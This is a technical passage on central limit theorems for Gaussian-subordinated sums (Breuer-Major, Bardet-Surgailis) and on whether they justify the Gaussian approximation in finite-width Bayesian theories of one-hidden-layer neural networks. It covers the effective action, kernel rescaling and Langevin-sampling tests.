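Correlations that decay slowly to zero fall between these two cases. Suppose C(k) behaves like |k|^(−D) at large distances. The condition of the 1983 theorem is then D > 1/m. When D < 1/m, Yₙ diverges, and the sum Σ F(x_k) has fluctuations of order n^(1−mD/2), which is larger than √n. *Limit theorems for p-domain functionals of stationary Gaussian fields* (2024) recounts that Taqqu found the limits for ranks 1 and 2, and Dobrushin and Major found them for every rank. The rescaled sum still becomes Gaussian for rank 1, but not for rank 2 and above. When D = 1/m, the limit is typically Gaussian again, but the scale has an extra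 logarithmic factor.

Breuer and Major used this threshold to show that their theorem does not follow from the usual limit theorems for weakly dependent variables. Let D = 0.4, and let G(x) equal x where |x| > 1.54 and −x where |x| < 1.54. The cut-off makes E[G(g)g] vanish, so G has rank 3. Since 3 × 0.4 is above 1, the sum of the G(x_k) has a Gaussian limit. There is also a one-to-one function of rank 2, and since 2 × 0.4 is below 1, its sum has a non-Gaussian limit. Both functions are invertible, so each transformed sequence determines the x_k. The usual mixing conditions measure only the dependence between distant stretches of a sequence, so they are the same for both sequences and cannot distinguish the two cases.

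Bai and Taqqu prove that any small enough non-zero shift of the argument reduces the rank of a non-constant function to 1, provided the shifted function has finite variance. For example, (x + z)² − 1 − z² = H₂(x) + 2zH₁(x). With D = 0.7, the unshifted sum fluctuates at order n^0.5 and the shifted one at order n^0.65, for any z ≠ 0. Rescaling the argument can also reduce the rank, because (sx)³ − 3sx = s³H₃(x) + 3s(s² − 1)H₁(x) has rank 1 unless s = 1. This instability is harmless when correlations decay rapidly, since the central limit theorem holds for every rank.

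The summability condition is close to necessary when the rank is above one and the correlations follow a clean power law, but not in general. Maini's doctoral thesis, which includes joint work with Nourdin, describes a large class of strongly correlated Gaussian fields for which central limit theorems still hold.

### Unequal terms and arbitrary correlations

The 1983 theorem does not apply directly to the projected activation. Correlations between training inputs do not depend on the distance between their positions in a list, each term has its own weight t_μ, and the array changes as the training set grows. Breuer and Major remark that stationarity is not needed if the sums Σ_j |E[x_j x_k]|^m have a common bound for all k. Pacelli and colleagues rely on a later theorem that also allows the function to vary from term to term.

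That theorem is due to Bardet and Surgailis (2011), in *Moment bounds and central limit theorems for Gaussian subordinated arrays*. For each n, let x₁, …, xₙ be jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variance one and correlations Cₙ(j, k). Let f₁, …, fₙ be functions, possibly different for each k and n, that have mean zero, finite variance and Hermite rank at least m. Then (1/√n) Σ_k f_k(x_k) converges to a Gaussian variable with variance τ² under four conditions:

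- **Bounded total correlation.** The sum Σ_j |Cₙ(j, k)|^m stays below a fixed constant for all k and n.
- **Decay with distance.** The quantity (1/n) Σ_{|j−k|>R} |Cₙ(j, k)|^m tends to zero as R grows, uniformly in n.
- **Slowly changing functions.** There is a family of functions φ_p, continuous in p between 0 and 1, such that the mean squared difference between f_k and φ_{k/n} tends to zero uniformly in k.
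- **A limiting variance.** The variance of the sum converges to a number τ² > 0.

Unequal variances cause no difficulty, because one can rescale each x_k to variance one and absorb the scale into f_k. The rank in the theorem is then the rank of the rescaled function.

Without decay with distance, bounded total correlation does not guarantee a Gaussian limit. Suppose every pair has correlation c = 1/√n and every f_k is x² − 1, with m = 2. Then Σ_j |Cₙ(j, k)|² is just below 2 for every n, so the total correlation is bounded. But the component g common to all the variables contributes √n · c(g² − 1) = g² − 1 to the normalised sum, while the independent parts contribute a Gaussian variable with variance 2, so the limit is not Gaussian. The theorem excludes this case only because the correlations do not weaken with distance. For 1,000 variables, a correlation of 1/√n is only 0.03, so the limit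 can fail to be Gaussian even when every pair is almost independent.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and in some cases the functions do not need to change slowly. For example, if the x_k are independent and f_k = (−1)^k F, the functions jump at every step and no continuous family matches them, but the classical theorem for independent variables still gives a Gaussian limit.

The proof extends the diagram count. Because φ_p is continuous in p, Bardet and Surgailis can cut the list into finitely many stretches and replace all the functions on each stretch with one fixed polynomial. They then show that all cumulants of order three and above vanish in the limit. Cumulants are combinations of moments, and only Gaussian variables have all cumulants beyond the second equal to zero. The theorem also gives the variance when the array is locally stationary, meaning that near each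 position p it resembles a stationary sequence. The variance τ² is then the average over p of the Breuer-Major variances at each position.

### How fast the sum becomes Gaussian

Moment methods give a limit but no error bound at finite n. Nourdin, Peccati and Podolskij (2010), in *Quantitative Breuer-Major Theorems*, bound |E[h(Yₙ)] − E[h(Y)]|, where Y is the Gaussian limit and h is a test function. One version of the bound holds for any h with a bounded second derivative, including e^(−u²/2), whose average is needed for the network calculation. F itself need not be smooth.

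The bound has three sources of error: the gap between the variance of Yₙ and τ², the contribution of the drawings that connect all the rows, and the truncation of the Hermite expansion of F at a finite order. If F is a single Hermite polynomial, there is no truncation error and the bound gives explicit rates. The table lists these rates, up to constants, for correlations that decay like |k|^(−D).

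| D | error bound for H₂ | error bound for H₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−0.5) | n^(−0.5) |
| 0.8 | n^(−0.3) | n^(−0.4) |
| 0.6 | n^(−0.1) | n^(−0.3) |
| 0.4 | no Gaussian limit | n^(−0.1) |

At the rate n^(−0.1), halving the bound requires about a thousand times as many terms, so the theorem can hold even when its approximation is poor for any realistic n. There is no universal rate for general F, because the bound also depends on how quickly the coefficients a_q decrease.

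Error bounds are simpler to state for smoother functions. *An Improved Second Order Poincaré Inequality for Functionals of Gaussian Fields* (2017) bounds the total variation distance by a constant over √n when Σ|C(k)| is finite and F has two continuous derivatives, the second with a finite fourth moment. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. Nourdin, Peccati and Yang (2019), in *Berry-Esseen bounds in the Breuer-Major CLT and Gebelein's inequality*, bound the same distance explicitly under minimal smoothness assumptions.

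The correction of order 1/√n comes from the skewness of Yₙ, as in the example with x² − 1. If F is odd, this skewness is zero, because changing the sign of every x_k changes the sign of Yₙ but not its distribution. With summable correlations, the leading correction for a smooth odd F is then typically of order 1/n.

These rates are for stationary sequences and one fixed function. Bardet and Surgailis extend the bounds of Nourdin, Peccati and Podolskij to non-stationary arrays, with an additional error for the distance between the array and its locally stationary limit. Their extension requires every f_k to be the same Lipschitz function (one with bounded slope), so it does not cover a sum with a different weight t_μ on each term, although their limit theorem does.

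## Whether training data and activation functions meet the theorems' conditions

The theorem of Bardet and Surgailis is about a sum of n functions of standard Gaussian variables, divided by √n. The projected activation has this form if n is the number of training examples P and x_μ = h_μ/√C_μμ is the pre-activation on example μ, rescaled to variance one:

u = (1/√P) Σ_μ f_μ(x_μ), with f_μ(x) = √(α/λ) · t_μ · σ(√C_μμ · x).

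The correlations are the entries of the input covariance C divided by √(C_μμ C_νν), and the dual variables t_μ are the coefficients of the functions. The load α appears because u is scaled by 1/√N where the theorem has 1/√P. These scalings differ by a constant factor in the proportional limit, so the limiting-variance condition only requires αtᵀKt/P to approach a positive number.

The other conditions restrict the data, the activation function and t. Pacelli and colleagues regard only the bound on total correlation as stringent. For an activation function of Hermite rank m, this bound requires the sum Σ_μ |C_μν|^m to stay below a fixed constant for every example ν as the training set grows.

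The functions must also change slowly along the list, whereas the entries of a typical t jump from one example to the next. Since a training set has no natural order, the examples can be sorted by t_μ. If the inputs have equal lengths, sorting makes the coefficients rise gradually, and the condition then mostly requires that no small group of entries dominates t. However, the condition of decay with distance also depends on the order, and sorting by t_μ will not usually put correlated examples next to each other. For independent random inputs this does not matter, because all pairs are alike.

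### Independent Gaussian inputs

Suppose that every input consists of N0 independent standard Gaussian numbers and that λ = 1. The diagonal entries of C are then close to 1. The off-diagonal entries have random signs and a typical size of 1/√N0, so the sum over the other P − 1 examples is about

E|g|^m · P · N0^(−m/2),

where g is a standard Gaussian variable and E|g|^m is 0.80, 1 and 1.60 for m = 1, 2 and 3. The table evaluates this for inputs the size of a 28 × 28 image, and again with both N0 and P a hundred times larger.

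| N0 | P | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 1,000 | 28 | 1.3 | 0.07 |
| 78,400 | 100,000 | 285 | 1.3 | 0.007 |

When P grows in proportion to N0, the sum grows like √N0 for rank 1, stays constant for rank 2 and goes to zero for rank 3. Both erf and ReLU have rank 1, so the theorem gives a guarantee for them only if P is at most of order √N0, which is about 28 examples for 784 pixels.

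Pacelli and colleagues conclude that functions of rank 2 and above pose no problem when P is proportional to N0. For rank 2, the theorem does not justify this conclusion, because the condition of decay with distance fails. Every pair has a squared correlation of about 1/N0 wherever the two examples are in the list, so leaving out all pairs closer than some distance R leaves the sum per example near P/N0 = 1.3, however large R is. The earlier example in which every correlation equals 1/√n fails in the same way, and its limit is not Gaussian. Here the random signs of the correlations prevent a non-Gaussian limit, but this does not follow from the theorem. Functions of rank 3 meet both conditions as long as P grows more slowly than N0^(3/2).

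### Why rank 1 is less of a problem than it looks

Pacelli and colleagues think the limit of √N0 examples is far too pessimistic, and they give two counterexamples, both activation functions of Hermite rank 1. If the activation is linear, its projection is exactly Gaussian for any P and N0. If it is quadratic with a linear term, they show directly that the Gaussian approximation holds when P is proportional to N0.

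Much of the condition's pessimism comes from its absolute values, which allow for the worst case, where the contributions of all the correlations have the same sign. The variance of a linear sum Σ_μ t_μ h_μ is tᵀCt, which is at most |t|² times the largest eigenvalue of C. For Gaussian inputs that eigenvalue is close to (1 + √(P/N0))², or 4.5 for 1,000 examples and 784 pixels, whereas the absolute values in one row of C add up to about 29.

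Pacelli and colleagues also point out that one can raise the rank by replacing the activation function σ(x) with σ(x) − g₁x, where g₁ = E[σ(g)g]. Odd functions of rank 1 then typically get rank 3, and other functions rank 2. For erf, g₁ = 2/√(3π) = 0.651. This is a drastic change, because the linear part it removes accounts for 91% of the variance of erf(g). The method also requires inputs of equal length. If the pre-activation has variance 0.5 instead of 1, the slope to subtract is 0.80, so a single value of g₁ leaves some examples with rank 1.

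The same idea works better if we keep the network unchanged and split u into two sums, one from the linear part of σ and one from the remainder. The linear sum is exactly Gaussian for every C. For an odd function such as erf, the remainder has rank 3, and the theorem applies to it even when P is proportional to N0. The two sums come from the same pre-activations, and dependent Gaussian variables need not have a Gaussian sum, but by Peccati and Tudor's result the two sums are independent in the limit. So for erf, independent Gaussian inputs and a well-spread t, the projected activation becomes Gaussian in the proportional limit. This goes beyond the argument of Pacelli and colleagues and supports their guess.

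The theorem narrowly excludes ReLU, because subtracting the mean and linear part of ReLU(h) = h/2 + |h|/2 leaves a function of Hermite rank 2. The quadratic example covers this case.

### The quadratic activation worked out

Let σ(h) = h + a(h² − 1), with inputs scaled so that C_μμ = 1. The two terms are the Hermite polynomials H₁ and aH₂, which are uncorrelated with each other, so the kernel is

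K_μν = (1/λ)(C_μν + 2a²C_μν²).

The exponent in E[e^(isu)], the characteristic function of u, is quadratic in the pre-activations. The average is therefore a Gaussian integral, which Pacelli and colleagues evaluate exactly. Write D for the diagonal matrix with the entries of t and z = s/√(λN). Then

E[e^(isu)] = det(I − 2iazDC)^(−1/2) · exp[ −½z² tᵀC(I − 2iazDC)^(−1)t − iaz Σ_μ t_μ ].

Now expand the logarithm in powers of z. The terms of first order cancel, because C_μμ = 1. The terms of second order add up to −½s²V, which is what a Gaussian variable of variance V would give. Everything that is not Gaussian sits in the higher orders, and the cumulant of order k ≥ 3 is

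κ_k = (k!/2) (λN)^(−k/2) [ (2a)^k Tr(DC)^k / k + (2a)^(k−2) tᵀC(DC)^(k−2)t ].

Pacelli and colleagues require the trace and the quadratic form in this expression to be of order P. Then κ_k is of order P/N^(k/2), which vanishes in the proportional limit for every k above 2. They describe this as a hypothesis about both the data and t, and they verify it for independent Gaussian inputs with all entries of t equal to one. In that case, the eigenvalues of C stay bounded at fixed P/N0, and its eigenvectors point in random directions.

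The formula also shows that it is enough for the entries of t and the largest eigenvalue of C to be bounded. If the entries are at most τ in size and the largest eigenvalue is Λ, the trace is at most P(τΛ)^k, and a similar bound holds for the quadratic form. This criterion reflects the signs of the correlations, whereas the summability condition depends only on their absolute values. It also covers the second-order term of ReLU, and the higher-order terms meet the theorem's conditions.

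Pacelli and colleagues confirm the result for the fourth moment using the diagram formula. The non-Gaussian pairings link all four examples, either in one of three closed loops, which produce the term Tr C⁴ in the excess given earlier, or in one of twelve open chains, which produce the term 1ᵀC³1. For a = 1 and 1,000 examples, the relative excess is 0.011 for orthogonal inputs and about 0.042 for independent Gaussian inputs of 784 numbers, because the correlations between the Gaussian inputs increase Tr C⁴ more than the squared variance.

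The third cumulant decays more slowly. With orthogonal inputs and a = 1, the skewness of u is 2.7/√P, or 0.085 for 1,000 examples. This has little effect because the network calculation uses only the average of e^(−u²/2). That function is even, so the skewness enters the average through its square. The error in the average is therefore of order 1/P, and the error in log φ is of order N/P. With N = P = 1,000 and V = 1, the exact log φ differs from the Gaussian value of −346.6 by about 0.14.

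### Real images

Grey levels are never negative, so any two images have a positive overlap unless one is black wherever the other is not. If every pair of images has a correlation of at least c, the sum Σ_μ |C_μν|^m is at least (P − 1)c^m, which grows in proportion to P for every m. For c = 0.5, m = 3 and 1,000 images, the sum is at least 125. Subtracting low-order terms from σ does not help, because a higher rank reduces c^m but the bound still grows in proportion to P.

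Subtracting the average image removes the common component but does not restore the condition. Baglioni and colleagues (2026) note that the number of dimensions real images occupy stays fixed as one collects more of them, so an eigenvalue at a given position in the spectrum grows in proportion to P. The typical squared correlation between two images therefore stays constant, and for m = 2 the sum is roughly P/d. Here d is the effective number of directions in the data, which is (Tr C)²/Tr C² for a very large sample. Gaussian inputs have d = N0. If images had d = 20, the sum for 1,000 of them would be 50, compared with 1.3 for Gaussian inputs.

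The experiments used images of this kind. Pacelli and colleagues trained on two classes each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, after converting the CIFAR-10 images to 28 × 28 grey-scale pixels. Baglioni and colleagues (2024) used MNIST and grey-scale CIFAR-10 images of 32 × 32 pixels. Neither paper mentions centring the images or scaling them to a common length, although the quadratic check assumes equal lengths. The Breuer-Major theorems therefore do not cover the datasets used to test the theory.

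The conditions are only sufficient, so when they fail, u may or may not be close to Gaussian. The earlier model of equally correlated variables gives an idea of how much their failure matters. Suppose every pre-activation has variance one and every pair has correlation c, because they all share a Gaussian component g. Let half the entries of t be +1 and half −1, up to an overall scale, so that anything common to all examples cancels in the sum. This is the relevant case because other dual vectors contribute little, for the same reason as with the non-zero mean of ReLU.

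Given g, the terms are independent and u is nearly Gaussian, but its variance depends on g. If g is large, all the pre-activations move to where erf is flat, so the differences between examples shrink. Averaged over g, the projected activation is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. For erf with c = 0.5, V = 1 and N = 1,000, log φ is about −333, while the Gaussian replacement gives −347. This gap grows in proportion to N, so it does not disappear in the proportional limit.

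The gap shrinks if the inputs are small. With pre-activations of variance 0.1 and the same c and V, the gap is only about 1, because erf is almost linear in that range and 99.5% of its variance comes from the linear part. MNIST digits with grey levels scaled from 0 to 1 have a mean squared pixel value of roughly 0.1, which is also the typical size of C_μμ at λ = 1. Later tests show that the theory predicts the errors of networks trained on MNIST well. If the experiments used this 0-to-1 scaling, the near-linearity of erf may be part of the reason, and the agreement would then be weak evidence that the theory works for strongly non-linear networks.

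### From one dual vector to the whole integral

Adding examples does not change the error at exceptional dual vectors concentrated on a single example, such as (1, 0, …, 0). Convergence along each well-behaved sequence of dual vectors therefore does not make the error small over the whole integral for Z.

Between this extreme and a well-spread vector the error varies smoothly. For orthogonal inputs of equal length, the relative excess of the fourth moment of u is

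κ · Σ_μ t_μ⁴ / (Σ_μ t_μ²)²,

where κ is the relative excess for a single activation. The ratio is one divided by an effective number of examples. That number is P if all entries of t have the same size, about P/3 if they are random Gaussian numbers, and 1 if t has a single non-zero entry.

Pacelli and colleagues neglect the concentrated vectors, and the natural justification is their small volume. For N = P = 1,000 and orthogonal inputs, with the dual vectors weighted by the infinite-width φ, vectors in which one entry makes up at least half of the squared length have about e^(−343) of the total weight. For erf, the true φ at such vectors is smaller than the Gaussian replacement, which reduces their share further. For the quadratic function with a = 1, it is larger. For example, with all of t on one example and V = 1, φ is e^(−233) instead of e^(−347). An increase by that factor would still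 raise their share to only around e^(−230).

This would be enough if the integrand were positive, but its factor exp(i Σ_μ t_μ y_μ) oscillates and makes most contributions cancel. At infinite width and zero temperature, the fraction that remains is exp(−½ yᵀK⁻¹y), or e^(−500) if yᵀK⁻¹y equals the number of examples, 1000. A region with a share of e^(−230) could therefore still contribute more than the final value of the integral, unless its own contributions also cancel. For well-spread vectors, errors in log φ that are small compared with N may likewise cause errors in the integral that are large compared with what remains after the cancellation.

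Shifting the path of integration removes the oscillation but creates another difficulty. Completing the square at infinite width centres the dual vectors on the imaginary value

t = i(K + T·I)⁻¹y,

and the calculation of Baglioni and colleagues (2026) has the same form, with a rescaled kernel. At an imaginary t the projected activation is imaginary too, so e^(−u²/2) becomes a growing exponential. A central limit theorem controls averages of bounded functions, not of this one. For erf the average stays finite, because the activations are bounded. For the quadratic function it is infinite at any width, since u² grows like h⁴ and the Gaussian density falls only like e^(−h²/2). In that case the shift is not even legitimate, although the original integral over real t is well defined.

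There is an exact way around the oscillation. Because φ(t) is the average of exp(−½ tᵀK̂t) over the empirical kernel K̂, one can integrate over t before taking that average, which gives

Z = E[ det(I + βK̂)^(−1/2) · exp(−½ yᵀ(K̂ + T·I)⁻¹y) ].

Every contribution to this average is positive. The distribution of a random P × P matrix, including its rare values, is then unknown, and a central limit theorem for u with a fixed t does not determine it. Baglioni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they cannot check their assumption about K̂ for every dual vector, so they also compare its predictions with networks sampled from the posterior.

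## The effective action and the generalisation error it predicts

After the Gaussian step, V = tᵀKt/N still couples all the dual variables inside the factor (1+V)^(−N/2). Pacelli and colleagues therefore use another delta function to make V a separate integration variable.

### The action in two variables

The conjugate variable r of this delta function runs along the imaginary axis:

δ(V − tᵀKt/N) ∝ ∫ dr exp[ (N/2) r (V − tᵀKt/N) ].

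The dual variables now enter only through the quadratic term −½ r tᵀKt. A Gaussian process with covariance rK would produce exactly this term, so the integrals over f and t work as they did at infinite width, with rK in place of K. The result is

Z ∝ ∫ dV dr e^(−(N/2) S(V, r)),

S(V, r) = −Vr + log(1+V) + (1/N) log det(I + βrK) + (1/N) yᵀ(rK + T·I)⁻¹y.

This is the effective action for one hidden layer. Two variables have replaced all the weights, and the factor N in the exponent justifies evaluating the integral at the stationary point of S. Setting the derivative with respect to V to zero gives

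r = 1/(1+V),

and setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

V = (1/N) Tr[K(rK + T·I)⁻¹] − (1/N) yᵀ(rK + T·I)⁻¹K(rK + T·I)⁻¹y.

Substituting V = 1/r − 1 back into S leaves a function of r alone, whose first three terms come from −Vr + log(1+V):

S(r) = r − 1 − log r + (1/N) log det(I + βrK) + (1/N) yᵀ(rK + T·I)⁻¹y.

Baglioni and colleagues (2026) derive this form directly from the random scale q that multiplies K in the gamma mixture. Here r is the value of q that dominates the posterior, and the stationary point is an ordinary minimum over positive r. If N goes to infinity with P fixed, the two terms that contain K vanish and the minimum moves to r = 1 (so V = 0), which recovers the infinite-width theory.

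### What each term does

The part r − 1 − log r does not depend on the data and measures how rare a hidden layer with overall scale r is under the prior. It is zero at r = 1 and positive elsewhere. The log-determinant grows with r, because a larger kernel spreads the prior probability over a larger volume of possible outputs and leaves less near the labels. The label term falls with r, because a kernel that is too small makes labels of the observed size improbable. Together, the log-determinant and the label term are −2/N times the log-likelihood of the labels in Gaussian process regression with kernel rK, up to a constant.

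Suppose N = P = 1,000, T = 0 and the minimum for the dataset is at r = 0.71. This value is about 6.5 standard deviations below the prior mean of q, and its prior probability is about e^(−27). But moving from r = 1 to r = 0.71 multiplies the likelihood of the labels by about e^70, which outweighs the low prior probability.

Baglioni and colleagues (2026) stress that the solution lies in the tail of the prior, where a central limit approximation for q is inadequate. In this example, a Gaussian with the correct variance would give e^(−21) instead of the correct value, e^(−27). At r = 1.41, it would give e^(−43) instead of e^(−34).

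### The rescaling factor at zero temperature

As T goes to zero, the log-determinant becomes P log r plus terms that do not depend on r, provided that all eigenvalues of K are positive. The label term becomes Ps/r, where

s = yᵀK⁻¹y/P

is the label-kernel score. Up to a constant, the action is then

S(r) = r − log r + α log r + αs/r.

Setting its derivative to zero and multiplying by r² gives a quadratic equation,

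r² + (α − 1)r − αs = 0.

The product of its two roots is −αs, so exactly one of them is positive:

r = ½ [ 1 − α + √((1 − α)² + 4αs) ].

At α = 1 this is simply r = √s. The table gives more values, together with V = 1/r − 1.

| load α | r for s = 0.5 | V | r for s = 2 | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 1.18 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 1.41 | −0.29 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.70 | −0.41 |

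If the labels were a random draw from the infinite-width Gaussian process, the score s would be close to 1, with a standard deviation of √(2/P). It exceeds 1 if the labels are larger than the kernel predicts, or if they vary along directions in which K has small eigenvalues. The data terms alone have their minimum at r = s, the scale that makes the labels most likely, and the prior alone has its minimum at r = 1. The solution always lies between 1 and s, and moves steadily towards s as the load grows.

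For linear networks, Qianyi Li and Haim Sompolinsky had already found this equation in 2021, in the form 1 − r = α(1 − s/r). For non-linear networks it also depends on the Gaussian replacement. The zero-temperature formula assumes that the network can fit its training set exactly. Pacelli and colleagues warn that their theory should not apply when P is much larger than N, so the formula's approach to r = s at very large load may not describe real networks.

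At positive temperature there is no closed-form solution, and Baglioni and colleagues (2024) minimise the action numerically. They work in the eigenbasis of K, so after one diagonalisation each evaluation of S is a sum of P simple terms, one per eigenvalue.

### Bias and variance at a new input

To predict the output at a new input x₀, Pacelli and colleagues add one more output and one more dual variable to the calculation. A single extra example does not move the stationary point at leading order, so the same r applies. The posterior distribution of the output is Gaussian, with

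mean Γ = r kᵀ(rK + T·I)⁻¹y and variance r k₀ − r² kᵀ(rK + T·I)⁻¹k.

The expected test error is again (y₀ − Γ)² plus the variance. These are the infinite-width formulas with every kernel entry multiplied by r, and the same substitution in the earlier formula gives the training error. Taking r out of the inverse gives

Γ = kᵀ(K + (T/r)·I)⁻¹y,  variance = r [ k₀ − kᵀ(K + (T/r)·I)⁻¹k ].

A finite network thus has the mean of an infinitely wide one at temperature T/r, and r times its variance.

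At T = 0 the factor r disappears from the mean, leaving

Γ = kᵀK⁻¹y,  variance = r (k₀ − kᵀK⁻¹k).

The bias is then the same at every width, so the width affects the test error only through the variance. For labels of ±1, Baglioni and colleagues (2024) also derive the test accuracy, which is the probability that a Gaussian variable with this mean and variance has the sign of the label. They describe it as the expected share of trained networks that classify the input correctly.

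Suppose a test input with label 1 has mean 0.466 and infinite-width variance 0.364, as in the earlier erf example. The predictions at α = 1 and T = 0 are as follows.

| | r | variance | expected test error | networks with the correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.257 | 0.543 | 82% |
| infinite width | 1 | 0.364 | 0.649 | 78% |
| s = 2 | 1.41 | 0.515 | 0.800 | 74% |

If the mean had the wrong sign, a smaller variance would lower the accuracy, because more of the sampled networks would give the wrong answer. So a width that reduces the squared error on every test input can still reduce the accuracy on some of them. Averaging the outputs of many sampled networks removes the variance and leaves the mean Γ, so at T = 0 the class predicted from this average does not depend on the width.

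### When a finite network beats an infinitely wide one

At r = 1 the left-hand side of the quadratic equals α(1 − s). If s is below 1 this is positive, so the solution is below 1 and the finite network has a smaller variance than the infinite one at every test input. Since the means agree, its test error is also smaller. If s is above 1, the infinitely wide network does better. For small loads the solution is approximately

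r ≈ 1 + α(s − 1),

so the first correction to the variance is proportional to s − 1. At fixed P, the predicted error rises steadily with N if s is below 1 and falls steadily if s is above 1. Experiments can test this from the direction of the learning curves alone.

The same criterion had appeared earlier in linear networks and in perturbation theory at fixed P. Pacelli and colleagues note that Tracey and Wolpert also found it for Student's t processes. The threshold is the same for the network and the Student's t process, but the size of the effect differs. When N and P are large, a Student's t process with N degrees of freedom multiplies the Gaussian-process variance by (1 + αs)/(1 + α). At α = 1 this factor is 0.75 for s = 0.5 and 1.5 for s = 2, compared with 0.71 and 1.41 for the network. The factors differ because the network's outputs follow a gamma mixture, as shown earlier, not a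 Student's t distribution.

The score s depends on the scale of the labels and the size of the training set as well as on the data. Doubling every label multiplies s by four. For the ReLU kernel and two classes of CIFAR-10, Baglioni and colleagues (2026) found that s grows roughly like P^0.3, so it doubles with ten times as many images. About half of s came from the smallest 30% of the eigenvalues of K. A task can therefore start with s below 1 and pass the threshold as the training set grows. If s keeps increasing for photographs, the zero-temperature r has no limit at fixed α, and one can only apply the formula at the actual N and P. The limit requires the two data terms of the action to converge as P grows at fixed load, which Baglioni and colleagues (2026) state explicitly as an assumption.

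### Stronger regularisation of the readout weights

The precision λ of the readout weights enters s as well, since K contains the factor 1/λ. Let this precision vary while the first-layer precision, and with it C, stays fixed. At T = 0 the mean Γ does not change, and s grows in proportion to λ. Write s₁ for the score and v₁ for the infinite-width variance at λ = 1. For large λ the quadratic gives r ≈ √(αλs₁), so the variance of the finite network is

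r v₁/λ ≈ v₁ √(αs₁/λ).

Pacelli and colleagues predict from this that raising λ will reduce the test error at every width, and that for large λ the error will stop depending on the width, because only the constant bias remains.

The infinite-width variance falls faster, like 1/λ, so which network has the lower variance can depend on λ. With α = 1 and s₁ = 0.5, the finite network's variance is 0.71 v₁ at λ = 1, compared with v₁ at infinite width. The two variances are equal at λ = 2, where s = 1. At λ = 4 they are 0.35 v₁ and 0.25 v₁, so the infinite-width network is better. Whether finite width helps therefore depends partly on how well the scale of the prior is chosen.

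The first-layer precision acts differently because it appears inside σ, so it changes the shape of the kernel and therefore the mean. Baglioni and colleagues (2024) computed the predicted accuracy for N = P = 1,000 over a range of both precisions. On the CIFAR-10 task, a larger readout precision always increased the predicted accuracy, but the best first-layer precision lay between 0 and 1. On MNIST, raising either precision increased the predicted accuracy.

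### A variance below zero

In the table of solutions, V is negative whenever s exceeds 1. This is peculiar because V was introduced as the variance of the projected activation, tᵀKt/N, which cannot be negative for any real t.

The sign comes from the labels. At T = 0 the stationary value is

V = α/r − αs/r².

The term α/r comes from the spread of the dual variables around their imaginary mean, i(rK)⁻¹y, and the negative term comes from the square of that mean. For s above 1, the negative term is larger in magnitude than α/r. Pacelli and colleagues set the lower limit of their integral over V at −1, which selects the positive root for r.

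The algebra after the Gaussian step is sound. If the factor (1+V)^(−N/2) held for all real t, the gamma mixture would turn Z into an average of positive terms over positive values of q, and the value 1.41 would have no special role. The factor itself is the weak point. For s = 2 and α = 1, V is −0.29 and (1+V)^(−1/2) is 1.19, but the average of e^(−u²/2) over a real variable u cannot exceed 1. The paper is using the formula for an imaginary u = iw, and 1.19 is the average of e^(w²/2) for a Gaussian w of variance 0.29.

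A central limit theorem does not control the average of a growing exponential such as e^(w²/2). If w is exactly Gaussian, rare large values do not dominate this average, because weighting by the exponential only raises the variance of w from 0.29 to 0.41. For a real network, one would need a separate bound on the tails of w. The theorems fall furthest short when the labels are poorly matched to the kernel, as in the CIFAR-10 task in the experiments.

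### Feature learning when the kernel is only rescaled

In this theory the labels affect the kernel only through the number r, which multiplies every entry of K. The eigenvectors of K and the ratios between its eigenvalues are the same as at infinite width, so the network does not learn to weight some directions in the data more than others. At T = 0 the mean prediction is exactly that of the fixed kernel. Baglioni and colleagues (2024) nevertheless call the global rescaling a main mechanism of feature learning in these networks, so the term "feature learning" needs some care here.

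The hidden layer does change. Baglioni and colleagues (2026) distinguish the rescaled kernel, which describes the outputs, from the empirical kernel K̂ of the activations. In linear networks, they point out, rescaling the former is equivalent to adding a term proportional to yyᵀ to the latter. For one hidden layer at T = 0, the posterior average of K̂ on the training set is

K + yyᵀ/(Nr),

apart from a correction of relative size 1/N. Activations on inputs with the same label become slightly more alike, and activations on inputs with opposite labels slightly less so. With N = 1,000 and labels of ±1, the shift in each entry is about 0.001, far below the random variation of about 0.03 from one network to another. Its effect adds up along the direction y, where it contributes an eigenvalue of α/r.

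This change leaves the mean prediction alone for a simple reason. On the training inputs and x₀ together, the added term is c·ŷŷᵀ, where ŷ lists the training labels followed by Γ and c = 1/(Nr). Kernel regression with the new kernel gives, at x₀,

(Γ + cΓ yᵀK⁻¹y) / (1 + c yᵀK⁻¹y) = Γ.

The hidden layer has learned a feature that points along its own existing prediction.

The rescaled kernel can also predict the outputs well when the activations change a lot. Baglioni and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers on CIFAR-10, scaling the output down by a further factor of √N, which strengthens feature learning. The last layer's empirical kernel developed clear blocks for the two classes. The rescaled kernel lacked these blocks, but the theory still predicted the test error well. The test error was lower than under the standard scaling, almost entirely because the variance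 was smaller.

At T = 0, the expected test error of a fully connected network with one output can therefore approach the squared bias of the infinite-width kernel but cannot go below it, whatever the width or readout precision. Baglioni and colleagues (2024) see this as a limit on what such networks can gain from finite width, and cite a large empirical comparison by Google researchers in support. Networks with several outputs or convolutional layers have a matrix in place of r, which can change the relative weights of different parts of the kernel.

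## Tests on networks with one hidden layer

The effective action predicts averages over the posterior, so testing it requires many networks sampled from that posterior. Ordinary training yields one set of weights per run, and those weights may not be typical of the posterior. The published tests instead add noise to gradient descent, scaled so that the algorithm samples from the posterior.

### Gradient descent with noise

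At each step, the sampler replaces the weights θ by

θ − η[∇E(θ) + λTθ] + √(2Tη) ξ,

where η is the step size and ξ is a fresh vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The term λTθ is ordinary weight decay and represents the prior. For small η this procedure is called Langevin dynamics. In the long run it visits each θ with a frequency proportional to exp(−E(θ)/T − λ|θ|²/2), which is the posterior. The average of the test error over a long run therefore estimates the quantity that the theory predicts.

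The run must reach equilibrium before the averaging starts. Along a direction where the loss, including weight decay, has curvature k, the effect of the initial weights decays over about 1/(ηk) steps. Only weight decay acts on directions that the data do not constrain, so k = λT there. With λ = 1 and η = 0.001, the decay takes about 100,000 steps at T = 0.01 and a million at T = 0.001. These directions matter because at low temperature they produce nearly all of the posterior variance at a test input.

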